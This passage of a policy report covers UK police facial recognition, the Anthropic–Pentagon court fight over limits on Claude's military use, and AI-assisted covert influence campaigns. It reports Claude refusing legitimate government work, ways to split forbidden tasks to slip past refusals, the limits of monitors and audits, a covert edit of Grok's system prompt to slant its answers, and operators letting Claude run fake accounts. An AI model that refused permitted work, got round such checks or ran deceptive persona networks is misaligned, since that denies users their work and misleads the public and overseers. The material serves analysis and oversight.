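Nobody was arrested because of a false alert that year. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* says that officers didn't stop four of the ten people wrongly flagged and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. If one counts only the false alerts, that is a small burden compared with 962 arrests.

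It is less clear how much crime the cameras prevent. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the Met tested cameras on street furniture in Croydon, in south London. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits them with 173 arrests, and cites a 10.5 per cent fall in crime in the area compared with a year earlier. But the Met also deployed extra officers with the cameras, and the published figures include no similar area without cameras for comparison. The arrests are much better evidence of the cameras' effect than the fall in crime, although some of those people might have been caught anyway.

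Other forces have had much less success than London's. Hampshire's police scanned 406,001 faces over a year and made 26 arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. That is one arrest for every 15,600 faces, compared with about one for every 3,100 in London. The railway trial cost more than £320,000 and produced no arrests from alerts. The cameras may be justified on a busy street in Brixton but not at a ferry port or in a market town, so London's results are weak evidence for using them everywhere.

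### The critics' case

#### Errors by ethnic group

The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year to September 2025 were black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant.

Ten false alerts are a small sample, but the Met's reply is hard to accept without more data. If 40 per cent of the people scanned had been black, and everyone had been equally likely to set off a false alert, the chance that eight or more of the ten would involve black people is about one in 80. If half had been black, the chance is about one in 18. About 14 per cent of Londoners are black, though the share is higher in many of the places where the Met uses its cameras.

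This doesn't prove that the software is worse at recognising black faces. The National Physical Laboratory tested it and found it balanced by ethnicity and gender at the thresholds the Met uses. The watchlist could also explain the pattern, because if it includes many young black men, innocent young black men are more likely to resemble someone on it. The harm to Thompson would be the same in that case, and testing the algorithm alone wouldn't fix the problem.

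Searches of recorded images have led to worse mistakes. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary in Milton Keynes. He spent nearly ten hours in custody. Officers had compared the pictures themselves before the arrest, but this check did not prevent the mistake.

#### Watchlists and protest

The Met describes each watchlist as "bespoke" and says it draws up the list less than 24 hours before a deployment and deletes it afterwards, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion*. But on 6 January the list had 16,843 people in Ilford and 16,834 in Harrow, on opposite sides of London, so officers probably start from one list for the whole city and make small changes. By 16 October the list had grown to 18,561 people.

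A long watchlist lets police catch more people with the same camera. It also makes it harder to justify choosing a particular street to scan, because officers looking for 18,000 people have a reason to look almost anywhere.

Critics also worry that people will stay away from demonstrations if police can identify everyone who attends. The High Court accepted that this could happen, but gave weight to the Met's rule that officers must consider the risk before each deployment. How well the rule protects protesters depends on how well officers apply it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Russia after Moscow police used facial recognition to identify a man who had staged a peaceful solo protest on the metro. Britain's courts are far more independent than Russia's, but a government that wanted to identify peaceful protesters could use the same cameras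 to do it.

### What Britain plans to change

On 4 November 2026 the British government promised a specific law on police facial recognition. The law would require deployments to be proportionate and based on intelligence, and would let police use the cameras only when they believe that wanted people could be in the area. With 18,000 names on the watchlist, most busy streets in London would meet that condition. According to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*, a coalition of 12 campaign groups wants a much stricter test, under which police would have to justify expecting a particular person to be there and get approval from a judge or another independent body.

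The government also plans a watchdog, a code of practice and compulsory independent testing for bias. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed these plans in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asked what would go into the law itself, how the law would define proportionality and whether the watchdog would have enough money. By 17 November the Police Reform Bill, which is meant to contain the new rules, had not reached Parliament.

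| | EU police under the AI Act | The Met in late 2026 | Britain's planned law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who authorises a deployment? | A court or independent authority, each time | Senior police officers | Not settled |
| Who checks an alert? | Police; two people from December 2027, unless the law exempts them | Police officers at the scene | Police officers, under a new code |
| Who can stop the programme? | The authorising body, by refusing permission; courts; the national parliament | The commissioner; a court, if somebody sues; the data protection regulator, within its powers | Also a watchdog, by asking a court for an injunction |

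So far, police chiefs have done the most to limit police use of facial recognition in Britain. Essex Police paused its cameras in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, although it later said it was ready to resume. The data protection regulator can examine how well officers are prepared to check alerts. In November it found that the Met doesn't refresh their training or officially record who has completed it, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. It still rated the force "reasonable" overall.

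About 18 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales use live facial recognition in some form, and the government is paying to triple the number of camera vans. The Met plans to put cameras on lampposts in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026 and in more of London from 2027. Big Brother Watch wants the expansion to stop until the new safeguards are in place. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told a House of Lords committee that police already had a legal basis for using the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*. After the April ruling she is probably right about the Met, but each force needs a policy that would pass the same test.

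The purposes are expanding too. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reported that the policing minister, Sarah Jones, said she wouldn't expect police to use the cameras to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. Yet according to IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry*, the Home Office is considering them for immigration enforcement, possibly including non-criminal breaches. Its trials at the Welsh port of Holyhead recorded 10,264 faces and two positive alerts. Police in the EU would need a new exception from lawmakers to scan crowds for people who had overstayed a visa, whereas ministers and officials in Britain could decide to do this themselves, subject to a challenge in court, unless the new law forbids it.

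## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set two limits on military use of Claude through its supply terms. The Pentagon rejected the limits and shut the company out of military work. Two courts have since ruled on whether the exclusion was legal and reached opposite results under different statutes.

### From a contract to an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through Anthropic's partner companies. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The fullest public account of what followed is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In it, Judge Rita Lin relied mostly on facts the government didn't dispute.

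Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar "all lawful uses" term into every contract for AI services.

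That month, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader, reportedly with Claude's help. An Anthropic executive then raised the operation with a Pentagon software supplier, and accounts of the conversation differ. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said the executive had questioned whether the use was proper. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary of the later appeal ruling, describes evidence that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic gave the court the press reports that identify the operation as Maduro's capture.

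Judge Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive's concern was legal, moral or technical. Anthropic took no steps to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department before the ban that he did not object to the use. The public evidence is therefore more consistent with an awkward question than an attempted veto. Still, an officer who heard about the conversation second-hand could reasonably have wondered what Anthropic would do next time.

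Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Judge Lin pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

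### What "all lawful uses" would allow

Under an "all lawful uses" contract, the government may use the model for anything the law doesn't forbid. Suppose an analyst wants to identify 800 people who attended protests in three cities. The analyst asks the model to match phone location data, which the department bought from a broker, with public social media posts and write a paragraph on each person. US law generally lets agencies do this without a warrant, so the contract would allow it too. Anthropic's terms would forbid it if it counted as mass surveillance, but it's unclear whether 800 people are enough for it to count.

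The term would also allow fully autonomous weapons, which Directive 3000.09 permits after senior review.

The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were mostly arguing about who would decide on such uses in future. The department could have accepted both limits without changing its current plans. Dropping them would have had no immediate effect either, but Anthropic would then have had to rely on a statement of intent that a later official could withdraw.

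Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It thought Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This is an engineering judgement that could change with a better model. On surveillance, Amodei told the department that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Making the model more reliable wouldn't resolve that objection and might make the problem worse.

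### The actions of 27 February and 3 March

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a firm that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll. The government later conceded that no statute allowed such a boycott.

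The department produced its written justification after the ban. Michael signed a four-page memo on 2 March, and the next day Hegseth made formal determinations under two statutes. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, so American forces could go on using Claude in the war with Iran, which had begun the day after the ban.

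Losing the contract itself would have cost Anthropic at most about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the wider measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defence contractors and other customers would leave. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of staying with it.

### Two statutes with similar wording

Both statutes let officials exclude a supplier to protect sensitive technology, but they define the risk differently.

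| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court that ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
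| Result | Exclusion struck down, 27 August 2026 | Exclusion upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. It had to, because a supplier excluded under the 2018 act must petition the D.C. Circuit directly (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). On 26 March, Judge Lin provisionally blocked the measures before her. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion under the 2018 act while it considered the case. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war.

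### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Judge Lin held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and hacks by hostile parties. Under that reading, a supplier doesn't become an adversary by openly and stubbornly insisting on contract terms, even if officials stop trusting it.

The government had to show some risk of sabotage, and its account of that risk changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic could switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that a model stays fixed once the department has deployed it. Anthropic can't access the model or see what staff type into it. Changing the model requires training a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Judge Lin replied that many technology suppliers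 could do this, and that the department decides when to install a new model.

She also found procedural faults. The law requires the defence secretary to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered, and Hegseth's letters didn't mention any. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

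Judge Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied heavily on the officials' words. Hegseth had condemned Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his post, and Michael had written in his memo that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process, since the company learned the grounds for its designation only through the lawsuit.

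Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Judge Lin also noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to buy AI from other companies.

### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the appeal ruling, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Katsas held that by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, Anthropic manipulates how the product works. The majority didn't think the 2018 act requires a bad motive. According to RedState, Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts with "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

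The majority had evidence that Claude had refused requests from government users. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the requests involved threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. In the best-documented case, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, were using the ordinary commercial model in 2025, and Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem. The case is therefore fairly weak evidence about Claude Gov, but it shows that training can block legitimate work nobody meant to forbid.

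Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", so it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor would have to "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

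The wording gives each side a reasonable argument. Congress chose the words "any person" in the 2018 act, although it already had a law about adversaries. The list also includes extracting data, which a company can do without malice. But the majority defined "manipulate" broadly, as "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Every developer does that to its own product. The National Law Review suggests that the government could now designate an online software company because it can cut off customers who don't pay, or an app developer because it can send updates.

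Officials must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority applied these conditions leniently. It let Hegseth choose a "clean break" over checking each use of Claude separately, and it doubted that the label had hurt Anthropic, which is reportedly valued at over $900 billion.

#### The disagreement over retaliation

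The two courts also drew different conclusions from the same sequence of events. In its reasoning on free speech, reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority stresses that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it. In January 2026, Amodei published a long article calling for limits on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted only after the company had finally refused the contract term. Judge Henderson didn't reach the free speech question, because she thought the statute didn't authorise the exclusion.

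The majority's explanation fits the decision to stop buying Claude quite well, but it doesn't explain the wider measures, which reached agencies with no military role and private business unrelated to the armed forces. A dispute over one contract term gave the government no obvious reason to go that far, but a wish to make an example of a critic would have given it one. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower exclusion than the one Judge Lin struck down, so both courts could be partly right about motive.

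### Where the case stands

The Pentagon's exclusion under the 2018 act remains in force, so contractors can't use Anthropic's products in work for the department. It isn't always clear what counts as such work. The National Law Review asks whether the ban covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude and only indirectly supports a defence contract. Judge Lin's ruling removed the legal basis for the ban at other agencies, though they can still choose different suppliers for lawful reasons.

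On 13 October, Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

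By early December the court didn't appear to have ruled on the request, and neither side had announced a settlement. The government appealed against Judge Lin's provisional order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The government doesn't seem to have appealed against her August judgment.

Parts of the government never stopped working with Anthropic. In April, Amodei met White House officials to discuss Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cited press reports from that month that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Mythos. It's hard to believe that an official who considers Mythos safe for finding software flaws also regards Anthropic as a likely saboteur, though the same official could think Claude is too unpredictable for combat.

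### The case for leaving the decision to the government

Americans elect a president and a Congress to decide how their armed forces fight, and can remove them from office, but nobody elected Amodei. If Anthropic may forbid one lawful use, it could later forbid others, and a rival company might refuse to support a war its founder dislikes. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. Michael welcomed the ruling because it meant no private company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command", MeriTalk reports.

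Commanders also need to know in advance whether a tool will work. A warship's crew might, for example, use software built on a language model to sort radar tracks. If the model mistook this task for autonomous targeting during an attack and refused, the crew could lose 20 seconds. Michael said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Judge Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility, but the crew in this example would have no time to call.

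Testing reduces this danger but does not eliminate it. If testers send 1,000 realistic requests and the model refuses none of them, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it wrongly refuses fewer than 0.3 per cent of such requests. A department that sends 50,000 of them a day could still get up to 150 wrongful refusals daily.

But any large language model may refuse unexpectedly, including one whose supplier has accepted "all lawful uses". The government conceded in San Francisco that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Unreliability is therefore a good reason to keep language models out of time-critical systems, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic. Commanders may even find it easier to plan around openly stated limits than around unexpected refusals.

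The democratic argument is stronger, but the law it relies on has gaps. "Lawful" uses include any that Congress hasn't yet considered, and what is lawful for autonomous weapons depends largely on a policy that the Pentagon writes for itself. Congress could fill these gaps, and the Senate's draft defence bill is an attempt to fill some of them. Until Congress does, deferring to the law often leaves the decision to the department that wants to use the system.

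### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Companies usually know best how their own products fail. An engine maker can decline to certify an engine for a helicopter it was never designed for without taking over military decisions. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits came from its knowledge of how its models behave, and that he wasn't second-guessing how the department runs operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

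On this view, if the government disliked a supplier, it was enough to buy from another one. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from. Forcing a company to give up its terms or be excluded from a whole industry could make engineers less willing to report what their systems can't do safely. Employees of OpenAI and Google, which compete with Anthropic, made a joint filing in support of it. The court's docket lists many briefs for Anthropic and apparently only one for the government, but this mostly shows which side organised more support.

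The argument from expertise is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. Anthropic knows more than the Pentagon about how often Claude misreads an image. It has no special knowledge of how much privacy Americans should have, so its limit on surveillance is based on a moral and political judgement. A company may still decline work on moral grounds, as many do, but it can't claim that the decision is purely an engineering one.

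### Objections to Anthropic's limits from the other direction

People who want firmer restraints on military AI have reason to find Anthropic's limits too narrow. The surveillance limit protects only Americans. Unit 8200 could have stored its archive of Palestinian phone calls under the same terms without breaking either limit. RedState notes that Anthropic also lets the Pentagon use Claude for weapons development and offensive cyber operations.

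The weapons limit has a similar gap because it applies only when no human makes the decision. It didn't cover Claude's reported role in ranking targets in Iran, since people approved the strikes. As the Gaza and Minab cases showed, a person can approve a strike without checking it properly. A limit requiring a minimum standard of review for each AI-recommended target would probably have affected far more people than a ban on weapons that the Pentagon said it didn't plan to run on Claude.

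Others object to a private company setting the rules, even rules they agree with. The digital rights group EFF argued in March that privacy shouldn't depend on the decisions of a few powerful people, but it supported Anthropic in court on free speech grounds. One can defend a company's right to refuse and still want Congress to make the refusal unnecessary. A company can also change its mind, for example if a new chief executive wants the contract more.

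### What other suppliers accepted

A company can drop its own rules on military AI, as Google did. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Its revised principles refer to human oversight and to widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but no longer list uses that Google rules out. OpenAI had removed a general ban on military uses from its usage policy a year earlier.

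In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI agreements with the same maximum value as Anthropic's. All three have since accepted some version of "all lawful uses" for classified work. OpenAI has published parts of its contract. The terms of the other two are known mainly from press reports, including one by The Information in April 2026 that described Google's.

| Supplier | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Control kept by the supplier |
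| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (terms the Pentagon rejected) | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | None over a deployed model |
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance | Not where law or department policy requires human control | Runs its own safety filters; can end the contract after a breach |
| Google (reported) | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight | Should not happen without appropriate human oversight | No veto over lawful operations; helps adjust filters on request |
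| xAI (reported) | No known limit beyond the law | No known limit beyond the law | None known |

OpenAI's wording on surveillance is close to what Anthropic wanted, at least since OpenAI added to it on 2 March. The addition also covers personal data the government has bought. But the word "intentional" allows officials to say they collected Americans' data by accident while looking for foreigners.

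OpenAI accepted a much weaker limit on weapons, one that adds little to the law and the Pentagon's own policy. Google's reported wording is looser still, because it uses "should not" instead of the stronger "shall not" and nobody has defined what counts as appropriate oversight.

Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to staff that The Information published. Anthropic had just lost the work to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. His criticism seems too harsh on one point, because OpenAI accepted a weaker rule but kept more ways to enforce it.

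The D.C. Circuit's reasoning would seem to let the Pentagon exclude OpenAI whenever it finds the company's filters inconvenient. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulating it, then running a filter that blocks requests surely does too, and OpenAI can change its filters at any time. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with several more companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so it now has less reason to accept any one supplier's conditions.

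### How a supplier can enforce a limit

The simplest way for a supplier to enforce a limit is to write it into the contract and, after a breach, sue or stop supplying the customer, but this works only if the supplier learns of the breach. Classified prompts stay on government networks, and an analyst who told Anthropic about a forbidden use could go to prison. The analyst could lawfully report it to an inspector general or to Congress, but neither has a duty to enforce a private company's terms. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were only contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them.

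Her finding is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's view that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", though both are partly true. Training makes a model refuse certain requests, and because the refusals are part of the model, they work even on a network the supplier can't reach. But a model has only the information the user gives it. If an officer uploads 40,000 phone numbers without names and asks which phones travelled together, the model can't determine whether their owners live in Ohio or Iran. The officer could also split a forbidden task into ten requests that each look harmless.

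Training a model to refuse suspicious requests more readily would catch some of these cases, but it would also block more legitimate work, as the health agency's staff discovered. Such training is the only limit a supplier can enforce inside a closed network. Since the September ruling, it also gives the Pentagon grounds to exclude the supplier, which makes it the limit most likely to lose the supplier its contract.

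Deployment controls mainly help a supplier that runs the model in its own cloud and can cut off a customer, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit. Claude Gov's monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. OpenAI's cleared employees may see more, but they must keep it secret, so they might be unable to describe a suspicious pattern to the managers who decide whether to end the contract. Trump's June memorandum also restricts suppliers from changing or disabling systems without government approval.

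An audit would check how staff had used the model. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each version of Claude before deployment, but those tests measure how the model behaves, not what people later do with it. Auditors would have to read a sample of the logs. An inspector general's office or a cleared outside firm could do this and report only the number of breaches to the supplier and the congressional committees, without revealing any operation.

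The published terms don't appear to provide for such an audit, and a random sample of prompts could miss rare violations. If officers made forbidden requests once in 100,000 prompts, a sample of 10,000 would have only about a one in ten chance of including any. Auditors would do better to start with the prompts that a monitor had scored as risky. They would also need a definition of mass surveillance precise enough to apply to a particular request, and neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published one.

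## Covert political influence with AI

Covert influence operations are coordinated attempts to shift political opinion while hiding who is behind them. Much of the evidence about how they use AI comes from AI companies that caught their own customers. These companies can see what people type into their ordinary commercial services, whereas Anthropic can't see what Pentagon staff type into Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024, though the total includes scammers and hackers.

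### What the software does

Software can find an audience for an influence operation by collecting public posts and sorting the people who wrote them by opinion and influence. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Chinese company GoLaxy collects 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese app WeChat, as well as posts from X and Facebook, and uses them to build profiles of individuals.

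The operators then need fake personas, and a language model can invent a job, a family and a set of opinions for each account and keep them consistent from one post to the next. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes staff, probably at a private Chinese technology company, who posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants, including students, mothers and clerks. They gave ChatGPT instructions in Chinese and got back English comments complaining that data centres were raising household electricity bills.

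Software can also handle replies by reading other people's posts, selecting which ones a fake account should answer, and writing the responses in character. Afterwards the staff count views, shares and deleted accounts, and some use a chatbot to turn the numbers into a report.

People still choose the political aims, obtain accounts and recruit influencers. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Mythos Preview model, reports that the model needed substantial human direction for most steps and couldn't manage a network of personas by itself. The version with full safety training refused from the start. Newer models may well need less direction.

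### Three operations

#### A business that let Claude choose the replies

In *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (April 2025), Anthropic reported that it had banned a commercial operator who ran more than 100 fake accounts on X and Facebook for clients in several countries. It said the operator had Claude decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a particular post. People set the aims for each client and seem to have left many of the individual replies to the software.

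The Hacker News (2025) reported that the accounts supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests. Anthropic thought the messages looked like the work of state-affiliated campaigns but couldn't confirm who the clients were. It found the operation with classifiers that flag suspicious requests and tools that summarise large numbers of conversations.

The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real users, and none of their posts went viral. "Engaged with" is a weak measure, because a fake account can comment on a stranger's post without the stranger reading the comment.

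#### The Chinese police and the Japanese prime minister

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the user asked it to polish a progress report on the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, 2026).

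The user's other reports described "cyber special operations" with 300 staff in one province and similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI couldn't verify most of this, but its investigators found a rare hashtag the user had mentioned on several websites. They could do so only because an official used ChatGPT as an editor. The operation apparently used other models for most of its own AI work.

The campaign did badly as propaganda. By late November, none of its YouTube videos that investigators found had more than four views. The user recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (under 0.3 per cent) got more than 300 shares or comments.

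The reports also described attempts to silence critics by forging an obituary for a living dissident, putting up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives, and posing as US immigration officials to warn a dissident to keep quiet. Some targets reportedly posted less or gave up. An operation can silence a critic without changing any reader's mind, so view counts understate the harm.

#### The GoLaxy documents

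The evidence on GoLaxy came from 399 leaked pages that Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, researchers at Vanderbilt University, publicized in August 2025. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. The documents indicate that it has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls it, according to Defense One (2025). The documents also include profiles of 117 members of the US Congress.

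According to the documents, GoLaxy tracked 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter accounts in 2020 to counter opposition to a new security law, and before Taiwan's January 2024 election it recommended messages to weaken the governing party (AI Incident Database). The messages were recommendations, which suggests that officials still chose what to publish. In a 2025 essay in The Salt Lake Tribune, Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company might be preparing to expand into the United States. GoLaxy denied having built a bot network or worked on elections.

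Leaked papers can reveal plans and clients that a supplier would never see. But a company that sells propaganda has reason to exaggerate in its own documents, and the leaked ones give little evidence that its work had any effect. Taiwan's governing party kept the presidency but lost its majority in parliament, and neither result can be traced to GoLaxy.

### Why most of the posts went unread

AI makes posts easy to produce but doesn't bring them an audience. In a case linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network with a large following, a user generated seven posts with one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed post got over 150,000 views on an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The accounts' existing followers probably explain most of that difference.

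Covert influence campaigns can also reach readers through existing news outlets. A ChatGPT user who was probably in Russia wrote articles under the name of Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't appear to exist, and African news websites published them. OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline. An editor could have stopped this without having to detect AI, by phoning the university named in Godsin's biography.

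The operations in suppliers' reports may not be typical, because they are the ones that used American models and got caught. Suppliers can also benefit from what they report. OpenAI, for example, needs data centres, so it gains when people associate opposition to them with foreign propaganda. However, its report acknowledged that the public concerns were genuine and that the Chinese posts got almost no engagement.

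Private contractors may also help explain why weak operations continue, since a contractor can report thousands of posts to a client even if hardly anyone read them. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes how for-profit firms have become part of China's censorship and propaganda system. The staff behind the data-centre posts probably worked for provincial governments.

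### When a chatbot's owner changes its answers

The owner of a popular chatbot already has its users' attention, which a fake account would have to compete for. The owner can change the chatbot's political answers for every user by editing the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software adds to each conversation. This takes minutes, and users don't normally see the prompt. Retraining the model takes longer but is harder to detect.

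Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok, which answers questions publicly on X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, on 14 May Grok began telling people about "white genocide" in South Africa regardless of what they asked, even in reply to a question about a baseball player's salary.

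The company blamed an unauthorised change both times (The Decoder, 2025). It said that somebody had edited the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May to make Grok give a particular response on a political topic (Gizmodo) and had bypassed the company's review process (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). It didn't say who. Musk had often claimed that white South African farmers were being persecuted, which made people suspicious, but no public evidence shows that he ordered the change.

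xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and to stop employees from editing them without review, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. In July Grok praised Hitler, and xAI blamed a software update that had brought back old instructions for 16 hours.

If xAI's explanation of the May incident is true, one employee could change what Grok told the public about politics overnight. The promised review would make that harder, but it wouldn't restrain the owner, who can approve any change. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok named low birth rates instead, according to the New York Times. Published prompts help outsiders notice such edits, but they can't reveal a slant that comes from training.

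People caught the May change because it was absurd. They would have much more trouble noticing a chatbot that made slightly better arguments for one side whenever taxes came up.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

#### One conversation against an expert

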